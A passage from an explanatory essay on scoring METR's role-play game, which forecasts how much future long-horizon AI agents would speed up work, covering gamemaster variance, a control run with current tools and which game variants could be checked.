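with g gamemasters and n players in total. Suppose G and P are both 0.3, which means that gamemasters typically differ from their average by a factor of about 1.35, and so do players. One table of three players gives an average that is typically off by a factor of about 1.41. Putting nine players at that table reduces the factor only to 1.37. Splitting the nine among three tables with different gamemasters reduces it to 1.22.

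Kwa's plan to rotate the game among METR's teams would produce several games, but each team does different work. To learn how much the gamemaster matters, two gamemasters would have to run the same project with the same description of the agent. Repetition can also improve accuracy. In Green's experiments, a single role-play was right 62% of the time, but combining the role-plays of each dispute gave the right answer in seven of eight cases. But running more games can't correct an optimism that all the gamemasters share.

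### Playing the game with today's AI

A control run would test that shared optimism. The team would play the same two simulated days under the same rules but with the AI tools it already has. It would then do the work for two real days and compare the results with the spreadsheet.

If the players finish 12 jobs in the simulated days but only 8 similar ones in the real days, the game has inflated their output by a factor of 1.5. Dividing ratings of three to five by 1.5 to correct for the same error would lower them to between 2 and 3.3. The correction might still be too small, because players remember how their current tools fail but have never seen the imaginary agent make a mistake.

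The control run could also test the gamemaster. METR could give the real agents the same instructions that players gave their simulated ones, then count how many of the jobs the gamemaster had ruled successful actually succeeded. If the gamemaster ruled that eight out of ten jobs succeeded and the real agents completed five, the rulings were probably too generous in the original game as well.

Players who have just planned two days of work may try harder to keep to the plan, which would hide some of the inflation. Different players could do the real work, but their speed would differ for unrelated reasons. Two days is also too short to reveal slow reviews or late mistakes, so someone should check again after a month. Still, the control run is the easiest of these changes to try because it doesn't require a better AI than METR has now.

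### Which of METR's variants could be scored

Kwa proposed four further versions of the game, which differ considerably in how soon anyone could check the players' forecasts.

| Proposed version | What METR could check | When |
|---|---|---|
| A 50-hour agent | Uplift on the same kinds of work | As soon as such an agent is available |
| Many projects at once | Number of projects in progress and finished | Partly now, with current agents |
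| AI research and development | Predicted bottlenecks and pace at an AI company | When such agents exist and a company shares its data |
| Infrastructure that makes full use of a 200-hour agent | Little, unless METR builds that infrastructure | Perhaps never |

The 50-hour version was the best candidate for a scored forecast because it was only about two doublings from the 12-hour baseline. At the two faster rates METR had estimated in January, 50-hour agents would have arrived between August and November 2026. If METR had played this version in the spring and kept the ratings, it could have started checking them by the end of the year.

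But METR would have had to decide in advance what counted as a 50-hour agent. Cotra's reported confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already included 50 hours. If METR's human times were all wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, an agent with a measured horizon of 50 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from about 22 to 115 hours. Without a rule, players who had predicted too large an uplift could say that the real 50-hour agent hadn't arrived yet. A workable rule would be to use the first public model whose central estimate from METR passes 50 hours, however wide the interval.

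METR would also need to keep access to the old tools as a baseline. It could then randomly assign people the old or the new model for similar jobs, as its November pilot did with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. METR should take the jobs from the players' spreadsheet, rather than use a script like the pilot's, and include some whose success is hard to check.

Public models are now so close to 50 hours that this version would hardly be a forecast. METR's original 200-hour agent is now about as far ahead of public models as the 50-hour agent was in February. A team that played the original game today, with a new baseline and sealed ratings, might be able to score those ratings by the summer of 2027.

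METR could try out the version with many projects, and the finer time steps it needs, in a control run with current agents. Players could predict how many projects they would keep going and how many they would finish in a month, then compare their predictions with the actual counts. Counting would miss any improvement in quality, so colleagues who didn't know which tools the players had used would also have to grade the work.

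A version of the exercise about AI research would be more valuable to forecasters but harder for outsiders to score, because a company may redact the evidence, as Anthropic did. Narrow predictions would help, such as the share of experiments that will be waiting for chips. The company could check these against its own logs and publish only whether they were right.

The infrastructure version is the least suitable for forecasting. Kwa said it would require everyone to imagine more, and if the uplift was small, the players could blame the missing infrastructure. It may still be the best version for deciding what to build. For example, if the players kept asking for a dashboard that tracks every agent's unchecked work, METR could build one and see whether people use it.
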